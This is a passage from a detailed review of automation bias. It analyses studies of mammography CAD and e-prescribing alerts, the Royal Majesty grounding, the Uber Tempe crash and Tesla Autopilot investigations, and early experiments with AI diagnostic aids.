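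Beliefs about an aid are also a poorer predictor of checking than they should be. Skitka's students thought their aid less reliable than it was, and still missed 41% of the events it failed to flag. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, mention several experiments in which people underestimated an imperfect aid. They also cite one by Merritt and colleagues, who found no evidence that people were better at spotting an aid's failures if they adjusted their opinion of it as its reliability changed. If people decided whether to check by weighing the chance of a failure, a more accurate idea of that chance should have helped.

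The rational account has most trouble explaining why students opened readings without taking them in. A student who has opened a reading has already done most of the work of checking, so ignoring the result makes little sense. A defender could answer that reading a number carefully takes more effort than clicking on it, and that students were saving that effort. But almost any lapse can be described as saving effort, so this answer risks making the account as hard to refute as the label it was meant to replace.

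According to the attention account, an aid draws attention away from the primary indicators. But the account includes no figure for how much attention they should have received, so nobody can tell a harmful shift of attention from the shift the aid was installed to allow.

An experiment could separate the two accounts by fixing every quantity in the rule. The experimenter would tell participants exactly how often the aid fails, pay them a stated amount for accurate tracking and deduct a stated amount for each missed event. The experimenter could then calculate the best rate of looking in advance. Participants who used their attention sensibly would look more often when the penalty rose or the aid became less reliable, and less often when tracking paid more. They would also miss about as many events as would be expected at the best rate of looking.

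The experimenter would also need a comparison group with no aid but as few events to find as the aided group. Most unaided groups in the early experiments were not matched in this way. If the two groups also had the same payments and the same amount of other work, any difference in their checking would have to come from the presence of the aid. The experimenter could also stop the task once, without warning, and ask what the gauges had just shown, to learn whether participants had taken in what they looked at.

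## Missed cancers and prescribing errors, 2004–2021

In breast screening, a specialist called a reader examines each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Computer-aided detection software analyses the same images and marks areas that may show signs of cancer. The software is a monitoring aid because the reader can see the whole image and is supposed to search all of it. Its designers meant the marks only to point out places a reader might overlook, and left the reader to judge whether a marked area looked like cancer.

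A reader has some advantages over the students who watched gauges, because the image stays still and there is no joystick to hold. But a cancer can be fainter or more ambiguous than a gauge in the red. A reader can therefore make an omission error either by failing to see the cancer or by seeing it and deciding it is harmless.

### Cancers the software left unmarked

In a British trial, 50 mammogram readers examined 180 cases twice, once with a program called ImageChecker and once without it. On average, the program did not significantly change the share of cancers or of healthy women that they recalled. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers did when the program missed a cancer. The trial included only about 16 such cases, so the researchers assembled a new set of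 60 cases. Thirty of these were cancers, deliberately including 20 that the program had missed. It had marked only the wrong places on 11 of the 20 and nothing on the other nine.

Twenty readers from the trial examined the new set with the program's marks. They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers using the program in the trial. To find out whether harder cases explained the difference, the researchers then gave the same set to 19 other readers without the marks.

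| Type of case | Recalled by readers with the aid | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks (12) | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 6% | 12% |

Readers using the program missed 79% of the cancers it left unmarked, while readers without it missed 54% of them. Much of this high miss rate was due to the difficulty of the cancers. Readers without the program missed only 10% of the cancers it had marked correctly, so people and software tended to fail on the same cases.

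Six experienced readers looked at the images again, knowing where each cancer was, and from their answers the researchers classed six of the 30 cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. The aid had not marked four of those six. With those four excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers when they used the aid and 54% when they did not. The difference was still statistically significant, but it was based on only five cancers.

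A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with the aid were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. Readers with the aid also had a printed copy of each mammogram, while the others had only a diagram for recording their findings.

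Judging by the table, the groups appear to have differed in their general readiness to recall anyone. Readers without the aid recalled more women of every type, including those whose cancers the program had marked correctly, where the aid should have helped. Their odds of recalling a woman were about twice as high in most rows and about three times as high for unmarked cancers, or about 2.4 times excluding the cancers that were probably invisible. Much of the gap between 46% and 21% could therefore exist because the readers without the aid were already more cautious. Having the aid may also have made readers less willing to recall women in general, but the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

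### What the readers knew about the aid

The trial's organisers had told readers how often the program usually placed marks and had shown them cases where it tended to place marks wrongly. They had also instructed readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. Readers in the follow-up study received the same instructions, so they had the films and an explicit duty to search them. However, the warning was mainly about false marks, and Alberdi and colleagues described no similar warning about cancers the program would miss.

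The researchers also concealed how much worse the program would perform on the new cases. It missed 67% of the cancers in the new set, compared with about 30% in the trial. The researchers feared that readers who knew this would use the marks differently, so they made the new set as similar to the old ones as they could. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire about the differences. Four of them thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five had found its marks more useful than in the trial.

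These readers were relying on the program's record on other cases. Their results don't tell us much about ordinary screening, where cancers are rare and the program misses fewer of them. They are more relevant to a clinic whose software becomes less accurate without anyone noticing, for instance because the clinic has started screening a different population.

### When no mark is real evidence

A reader who worries less about an unmarked image may be reasoning well. Suppose 1% of women screened have cancer, and an aid marks 90% of cancers (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of healthy women's images unmarked (its specificity). Bayes' rule gives the chance that a woman with an unmarked image has cancer:

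P(cancer, given no mark) = (0.01 × 0.10) ÷ (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.001 ÷ 0.892 ≈ 0.11%

Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer. The aid leaves ten of these women unmarked, along with 8,910 of the 9,900 healthy women. So ten of the 8,920 unmarked women have cancer, or about one in 900, compared with one in 100 before the aid analysed the images.

The absence of ImageChecker marks was weaker evidence, because the program placed about two marks on an average case and so marked many healthy women. Each set of 60 cases in the trial contained one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked healthy cases, so roughly 15% of the unmarked cases were cancers, compared with a third of all cases. In the follow-up set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases (33%) were cancers, compared with half of all cases. The lack of marks still lowered the chance of cancer, but a reader who had learned from the trial to regard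 unmarked cases as probably healthy would now have been wrong about one in three of them.

Relying on the absence of a mark becomes an error when it leads the reader to miss evidence a search would have found. Suppose a reader using the 90% aid sees a shadow that would normally mean a 20% chance of cancer. If the aid's result is independent of how the shadow looks, the absence of a mark divides the odds by nine and lowers the chance to about 2.7%. A clinic that recalls every woman whose chance exceeds 2% should still recall this one. A reader who skipped the search because there was no mark would put the woman's chance at 0.11% and not recall her.

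A reader can also search carefully and then give too much weight to the absence of a mark. The 90% figure is an average over all cancers, and the aid may be much worse at detecting faint ones. If it marks only 30% of cancers that look like this shadow, and still leaves 90% of similar harmless shadows unmarked, the absence of a mark lowers the chance of cancer only from 20% to about 16%. In mammography, the cancers that ImageChecker missed were also the ones that people found hard, so readers most need to know how reliable the aid is on difficult cases. A single overall figure doesn't show this.

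The search still has value when the chance of cancer is low, because the ten unmarked cancers are the only ones a human backup can add to those the aid has marked. A reader who passes every unmarked image will be right about 99.9% of those women but will miss all ten cancers. Under the rule for when a check is worth making, skipping the search makes sense only if the time saved is worth more than finding those ten cancers.

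### Other causes of omission errors

Results from the original trial had hinted that readers took a lack of marks as evidence that a case was normal, although the program was not designed to identify normal cases. Alberdi and colleagues compared each reader's decisions on the same case with and without the program, and found that about 28% of decisions changed. Readers who were unsure about a healthy woman without the program tended to move towards not recalling her when they had it.

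In 2009 Alberdi and colleagues described several ways an aid could cause omission errors without making readers lazy. For example, a reader may notice something suspicious but discount it because the program has not marked it. The trial's procedure forbade readers to cancel a recall for this reason, but a reader who waited to see the marks before deciding could still be influenced without breaking the rule.

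Limits on recalls could have a similar effect. A screening service can follow up only so many women, so if the aid's marks lead to more recalls, readers may demand stronger evidence before recalling women whose images are unmarked. This could be reasonable if the marks help readers find more cancers than the stricter standard makes them miss. Even then, readers would fail to recall some women with cancer whom they would have recalled without the aid.

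The reader also has to examine each false mark and decide why it is there, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. Making an aid more sensitive to catch more cancers usually produces more false marks, so it could make readers worse at finding the cancers the aid still misses. Several obviously false marks close together may even lead a reader to dismiss a correct one among them.

Finally, readers may rely on an aid they do not trust when a case is so uncertain that they have little else to guide them. Alberdi and colleagues found that the program could affect readers' decisions even when they said they mistrusted it.

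A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another or make it worse. For example, requiring readers to record a provisional decision before seeing the marks should encourage a full search, but it would add to the time pressure, and readers might still apply a stricter standard to unmarked images. The proposed causes are plausible and drawn from the mammography work and earlier research, but no experiment had measured how much each contributed.

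According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a further analysis of the British trial found that CAD had both helpful and harmful effects, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case. These effects could largely cancel out in the trial's overall result, so average results are of little help in separating them.

In a study of more than 429,000 mammograms from American clinics, Joshua Fenton and colleagues found more false positives and 20% more biopsies after clinics introduced computer-aided detection (Patient Care Online, *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes*, 2007). In the British follow-up study, by contrast, readers with the aid recalled fewer healthy women. The American result counts against the idea that having an aid always makes readers less willing to recall anyone. But readers in those clinics could have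 recalled more women because of false marks while becoming less willing to recall women because of unmarked areas, and the totals would not show this.

### Prescribing errors with no alert

The closest medical parallel to Skitka's experiment is *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), which avoids the problem of comparing different readers. In the study, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees each prescribed for nine imaginary patients. Every patient's list of medicines included one that was unsafe for them, and an independent pharmacist rated the possible harm as significant, serious or potentially lethal.

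For three patients, the prescribing system had no alerts, and the experimenters told students this and advised them to check for errors using the drug reference. For another three, it correctly warned about the unsafe medicine. For the remaining three, it gave no alert for the unsafe medicine and a false alert for a safe one. The experimenters randomly varied which patients appeared in each condition, so differences in case difficulty cannot easily explain the results.

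The experimenters warned the students that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and that they should "always double check" with the reference. They also told the students to treat each patient as real and to believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert. The reference was built into the prescribing system, and the students had no time limit. However, the students did not know which kinds of error the system could detect, and the training video showed it working correctly.

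Students missed 49.1% of the unsafe medicines when they had no alert system, 8.3% when the system correctly flagged the medicine, and 77.8% when the system failed to flag it. The instruction to double-check was firmer than any in Skitka's 80-student experiment, but it did not prevent a large rise in omission errors.

If these miss rates did not change with the system's reliability, it would need to flag only about 41% of the errors to reduce the total number students missed. Flagging 95% would reduce the share missed from 49.1% to about 12%.

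False alerts also affected the students, who withheld a safe medicine in 64.3% of cases after a false alert, compared with 7.4% without alerts. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) says that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. The prescribing results give this little support. Compared with having no alerts, a missing alert reduced correct decisions about unsafe medicines by 56%, and a false alert reduced correct decisions about safe ones by 61%. But this is not a direct test, because a missing alert is less explicit than a message that a case is normal.

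### Whether heavy workload is necessary

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention. The medical students had only one task, yet they still missed far more errors when the alert system failed to flag them than when they worked without alerts.

Lyell and colleagues also tried to make the task harder. Some patients needed eight medicines instead of three, and had more symptoms, test results and other details to consider. When no alert appeared, students missed 75.0% of errors in these longer cases and 79.2% in the shorter ones, which was not a significant difference. In other cases, the computer interrupted students while they were reading about a drug and made them calculate a dose. With these interruptions, they missed 79.3% of the errors that had no alert,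 almost exactly the same share as without them.

These results show that the effect does not require doing several tasks at once, but they are weaker evidence that workload is irrelevant. The longer cases did not significantly increase omission errors among students working without alerts either, so the added difficulty may have been too small to matter. The interruptions were brief, and the half-finished prescription stayed on the screen, reminding students where they had stopped. The analysis also left out cases in which the interruption never appeared, most of them from the condition without alerts.

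The students may have skipped checks even without competing work because checking a prescription took more effort than watching a gauge. A gauge can be checked at a glance, so in 1993 people with nothing else to do caught nearly everything. To check a prescription, a student had to open a reference, find the relevant passage and compare it with the patient's details, perhaps for several medicines. Skipping this let the student finish sooner.

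*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) systematically reviewed studies from medicine and other fields. It also found automation bias in people doing a single task, usually diagnosis rather than monitoring, when checking the automation was complex. However, few studies had reported a statistically significant difference from a group without the aid, which limits how confident we can be in the effect, even with many published examples.

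### The false alert as a possible confound

Every patient with a missing alert also had a false alert for another medicine. A student who dealt with the false alert might have assumed it flagged the only problem on the list and stopped searching. The false alert also linked directly to the drug reference for the safe medicine, which could have led the student to check that medicine instead of the unsafe one. Some of the rise from 49.1% to 77.8% may therefore have come from the false alert distracting students rather than from the missing alert.

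Real systems also produce false alerts, so the combination is not unrealistic, but it makes the effect of a missing alert alone harder to estimate. The experimenters could have separated the two effects by adding patients for whom the system gave no alerts while students believed it was working. Comparing students who accepted the false alert with those who rejected it would have been a weaker test, because those who rejected it may have been more careful or known more about medicines.

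The instructions also differed slightly. For patients without alerts, the experimenters specifically advised students to use the reference. Students may have taken this advice more seriously than the general instruction to double-check, which they had when using alerts. The experiment therefore compares having a working alert system and a warning about it with having no alerts and direct advice to look things up. As in the earlier laboratory work, no group used the aid without a warning.

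### What the students checked

The prescribing system recorded which drug references students opened. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera used this record to examine the same experiment, leaving out the interrupted cases.

| | No alert system | Alert missing |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the reference for the unsafe medicine | 47.1% | 15.4% |
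| Missed the error after opening it | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| Missed the error without opening it | 57.5% | 82.8% |
| Missed the error overall | 47.1% | 77.1% |

Students were about a third as likely to look up the unsafe medicine when they had an alert system that failed to flag it. This is direct evidence that the aid reduced checking, though the false alert may again have contributed by sending them to a different page.

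Less frequent checking explains only part of the omission errors. If students with a missing alert had opened the correct reference as often as those without a system, and the miss rates in the second and third rows had stayed the same, they would still have missed about 65% of the errors. That would close only 12 points of the 30-point gap. The estimate is rough because students who chose to open the reference probably differed from those who did not.

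Students who did not open the reference could still recognise an unsafe medicine from what they knew. They did so about 42% of the time when they had no alert system, but only 17% of the time when they had one and it failed to flag the medicine. They may have given the medicine less thought, or doubted their own suspicions because the system had not confirmed them, as a mammogram reader might dismiss a suspicious area because the aid had not marked it.

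The medical students opened the correct reference 37 times despite the missing alert, but still missed the error 17 of those times. Manzey's students had likewise opened readings that contradicted their aid without taking them in. The medical students' misses are harder to interpret, because some may have read the page and misunderstood it. More than a third of the students without an alert system also missed the error after opening the right page.

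In cases where students opened at least one reference, those who missed the error spent about 25% of their time reading references, compared with 28% for those who caught it. The difference was statistically significant but too small for a supervisor to identify the students who had missed the error by their reading time.

Another analysis of the experiment, which Lyell and colleagues summarised in 2019, found that students who made omission errors reported less mental effort than those who did not. This counts against overload as the main cause of the errors. It does not prove that the students were careless, since a student who sees no reason to look something up will find the task easier.

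### What clinical reviews recommended

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators*, reviewed the evidence, focusing on healthcare. Most research showed that decision aids improved performance overall, but the reviewers warned that people often failed to recognise the new errors the aids introduced. They identified workload, task complexity and time pressure as influences on automation bias. They listed possible remedies, including training, emphasising accountability, changing where advice appears on screen, showing the aid's confidence level, and giving information instead of a recommendation.

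Of these, only training and accountability can work when the aid displays nothing, and only accountability reduced omission errors in the earlier experiments with students.

Lyell and Coiera suggested reducing the mental effort that decisions require. This is compatible with the later finding that students who missed errors had made less effort, if people skip checks they expect to be laborious and then find the task easy. In that case, designers could do more by shortening the check than by telling people to try harder. For instance, a prescribing system could show the main dangers of each medicine beside the patient's allergies and conditions, whether or not it had raised an alert. The prescribing experiment did not test such a display, and doctors might stop reading it if it appeared with every prescription.

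## Ships and cars whose operators were told to keep watch, 1995–2026

Accident investigators start with one failure that nobody caught in time and work backwards through logs, recordings and testimony. They can also examine how an employer trained and supervised the people on watch, which short experiments leave out.

### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, traced the error to a loose cable. This account follows its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

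An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. Within about an hour of departure, the receiver's antenna cable came loose and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. These estimates did not account for wind and current, which pushed the ship off its track by an average of half a mile an hour for the next 33 hours.

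To help the officers catch this kind of fault, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if that differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But once the cable failed, the GPS receiver and the autopilot both used the same compass and speed readings, so their positions matched until the ship reached the shoal. The alarm stayed silent, as it would have without the fault, so its silence was no evidence that the position was right.

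In the officers' experience, GPS faults had lasted a few minutes, made the radar map jump about and usually set off the alarm. The NTSB thought the officers had come to rely on the alarm instead of checking the receiver, a reversal that Wiener and Curry had called "primary/backup inversion" in 1980. The NTSB had seen the same pattern in the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet near Detroit, whose crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the wing flaps before take-off.

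A guide posted on the bridge told each officer that "your primary responsibility at all times is the safe navigation of the vessel". A company circular required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but did not say how. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. But nobody had told the officers that the alarm could not detect a receiver in dead-reckoning mode.

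The officers also had several ways to check. The receiver displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters, meaning it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them. Yet every hour they read the ship's coordinates from the same screen and plotted them on a chart, which the master had ordered as a check on the automation. Because the coordinates came from the faulty receiver, the plots matched the autopilot's map and seemed to confirm it.

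Loran-C, a separate system using radio stations on land, would have exposed the error. It showed the correct position where the ship ran aground, and the NTSB found no sign that it had failed earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship drifted steadily, they were about 14 miles apart by then, in a different direction from the one he described. He may have misremembered, as the airline pilots did after the false fire warning. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

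Even a conscientious officer might have learned little from comparing them early in the voyage, because the navigator expected differences of up to a mile near Bermuda and the ship would have taken about two hours to drift that far. The comparison became more useful every hour, but as the voyage continued without incident, the officers had less and less reason to make it.

### Signs that the officers explained away

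The errors of the last few hours were different because the officers now had evidence in front of them. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably another buoy, about 17 miles to the west, that happened to appear at the right time. He couldn't identify it by eye because of glare from the setting sun, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

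The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy. He told the master that he had seen it, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights that turned out to be on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. His radar was set to a range of six miles, and switching it to twelve would have shown him the island.

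The second officer received information that contradicted the map on his console, but he gave it less weight than the map. These errors differed from the omission errors of Skitka's students, who failed to look at a gauge. Checking more often would not have helped the officer, because he explained away whatever he found.

The ship also had a depth alarm, which officers normally set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. Someone had left it at zero, the setting used in harbour to stop it sounding continually. At the normal setting, it might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

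The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation among the probable causes, along with poor training, the design of the bridge equipment and the second officer's inaction. The case for blaming the design is strong. The receiver marked its data as invalid when it lost the satellites, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The receiver's own alarm was a one-second chirp in the chart room, behind the officer's console, and the installer had not connected the receiver to a louder external alarm. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build systems to compare independent position sources and alert the crew when the positions differ, which would automate the check that the officers had neglected.

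### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An experimental system was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The system did much more than a monitoring aid, but the operator still had to watch for events it might mishandle. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually full record of what the operator had been taught and where she looked.

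She was far more thoroughly prepared than any laboratory participant. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and covered the system's limitations. Trainees practised on a closed course where motorised dummies moved into the road, some of them away from crossings. They learned to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot over the brake, and had to pass a written test and a driving test. Uber banned phone use and could dismiss operators who broke the ban. She had completed the test route 73 times with the system driving.

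The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her previous positions each time. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second at that point, partly to avoid braking hard for false alarms and partly to let the operator act. An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, so in practice the operator had no warning.

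The operator could have seen the woman without the system's help, because the street lighting was adequate and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

The operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. A camera in the car showed that she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. Just before the crash, she looked down for about five seconds, then looked up one second before impact.

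The length of each glance mattered more than the total time spent looking down. A driver who looks down for half a second at a time can still notice a hazard that leaves two seconds to respond, even if she spends a third of the journey looking down. In her last three minutes of driving, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

### How Uber supervised its operators

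Uber could have discovered this behaviour, because every test car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors seldom watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because checks were so rare, the true number could have been much higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

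She was therefore responsible for monitoring but had little reason to expect anyone to ask how she did it. In the 2000 experiment, students made fewer omission errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy. Uber threatened a severe penalty, but an operator who had never been checked could reasonably think she was unlikely to receive it.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. That person had mainly recorded events on a laptop, which Uber thought the driver could do alone on a simpler tablet. Skitka's results with pairs of students suggest that a second person is not a full, independent backup. But a colleague in the passenger seat could have seen the phone, which is much easier to notice than a brief event on a gauge.

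When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used two people per car and a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It also left on Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, which it had disabled during automated driving before the crash because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the automatic braking alone would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements. These results may be optimistic because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally.

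### Whether complacency caused the crash

The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It named her failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objected to this ranking. He argued that so many routine trips over the same route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that "automation complacency" is a folk-psychology idea that locates the fault in the operator's mind.

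The circularity objection is weaker here than for most accident reports, because the camera recorded where she looked before anything went wrong. The board's claim that automation caused her distraction is harder to establish. People also look at phones in ordinary cars, and a lapse in concentration during a dull hour does not fully explain why someone would start a television programme before setting off. Green's word "inevitable" is too strong, because one operator's behaviour cannot show what everyone would do after 73 trips.

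In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator, who had the duty to monitor, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### What an accident file leaves out

These two cases prove that training, an explicit duty and good primary indicators are not always enough. Like the early aviation incident files, they cannot show how often such arrangements fail, because they leave out the hazards that operators caught. Suppose test drivers meet 1,000 hazards that their cars mishandle and catch 990. Investigators will study the ten crashes and may find an inattentive driver in every one. If the drivers caught only 500, investigators would have more crashes to study, but the individual files would look the same.

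Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside marked crosswalks. The software probably handled many of these encounters, or an operator noticed in time, but the crash file does not record how many of each there were.

The two cases also don't show whether automation made the accidents more likely, because they have no comparison group of unaided people, as Skitka's experiment did. The NTSB compared the Tempe operator with an attentive driver, but drivers without automation are not always attentive. They too hit pedestrians at night, and ships ran aground long before they had GPS.

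### Driver assistance on public roads

Many drivers now have a similar job with much less training. Level 2 driver-assistance systems steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. According to the NTSB, driver inattention and overreliance on automation were among the probable causes of crashes involving such cars in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect when drivers were not engaged and alert them.

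In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in which it had reviewed 956 reported crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. That is longer than the Tempe operator had, so many of these drivers probably had time to act.

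Field trials can follow the same drivers before anything goes wrong. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts. After a month, drivers whose cars could steer within a lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Only ten people had this system, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts this kind of gradual decline, which Manzey did not find in two-hour sessions.

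Reminders change behaviour, but not always as their designers intend. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The car reminded them to put their hands on the wheel and gave stronger warnings if they did not. Over the month they let fewer reminders escalate, but they also took their hands off again sooner once the reminders stopped. They had learned how to stop the reminders, which is easier than watching the road. A camera that follows the driver's eyes measures something closer to attention, but it would also have missed the inattention of the students who opened readings without taking them in.

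Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to add more prominent alerts and further checks on drivers' attention. The software update could also suspend automated steering for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks. The threat of suspension gives drivers a reason to comply, but only in ways that the car can detect. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate, because updated cars had continued to crash. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

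Courts have begun to divide the blame between drivers and manufacturers. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. A verdict like this gives a manufacturer a financial reason to care whether its drivers are watching, though it doesn't measure what caused the crash.

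### Design and organisation

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argued in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that errors like these arise at three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. They used Tesla drivers to illustrate the user level. For design, they compared Airbus, whose software normally keeps pilots within fixed limits, with Boeing, which has traditionally left pilots more authority. Boeing departed from that approach with software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down, and did not tell pilots about it, although they were responsible for the aircraft.

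Their organisational example compared two American air-defence systems. In Iraq in 2003, the Army ran its Patriot missiles largely automatically, and they shot down two friendly aircraft. The Navy's AEGIS system can also fire automatically, but its crews kept closer control and trained more for that role. The Patriot shootings were mainly commission errors. The two systems also faced different threats, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training or doctrine.

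## AI decision aids, 2023–2026

Most of the aids described so far watched for a short list of events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or a medicine unsafe for a patient. Many newer aids use machine learning, in which software derives rules from large numbers of examples. Language models, the machine-learning systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also write whole answers, such as a diagnosis with reasons or a summary of a patient's record. Someone who relies on one may have to notice an omission in several paragraphs of fluent text.

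Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report*. They cited research on aviation and monitoring tasks in which people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag, and also acted on its wrong advice. They noted that those systems did not use AI. They also cited evidence of automation bias with AI, both in highly automated tasks and in assisted decisions such as medical diagnosis. But the AI experiments they described in any detail concern people who leave a wrong suggestion uncorrected or shift towards a chatbot's opinions. Their explicit evidence that people miss unflagged problems comes from the older systems without AI.

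In the main experiments since 2023, researchers show people a wrong answer and count how many accept it. This measures commission errors but not omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. Commission error rates may be a poor guide to omission errors, since Wickens and colleagues had already found that wrong advice and missing advice do different amounts of harm.

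Suppose an AI aid analyses a chest scan that shows a collapsed lung. If the aid reports that the lungs look normal and the doctor agrees, the doctor has followed wrong advice. If it accurately describes a small nodule but doesn't mention the collapse, and the doctor misses the collapse too, the doctor has made an omission error. The patient goes untreated in both cases, but in the second the aid made no false claim for the doctor to check.

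### Wrong answers on medical images

The largest effect comes from an experiment with 27 radiologists that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that each radiologist read 50 mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

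| Reader's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could check the AI's suggestion against each mammogram. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

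This comparison overstates the harm because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions. The right suggestions probably helped some readers, so part of the drop is the loss of that help. The figures also combine wrong categories that were too high with those that were too low, and only a category that is too low could lead a reader to dismiss a cancer. An aid that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases after a perfect start is also unusual, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary clinics.

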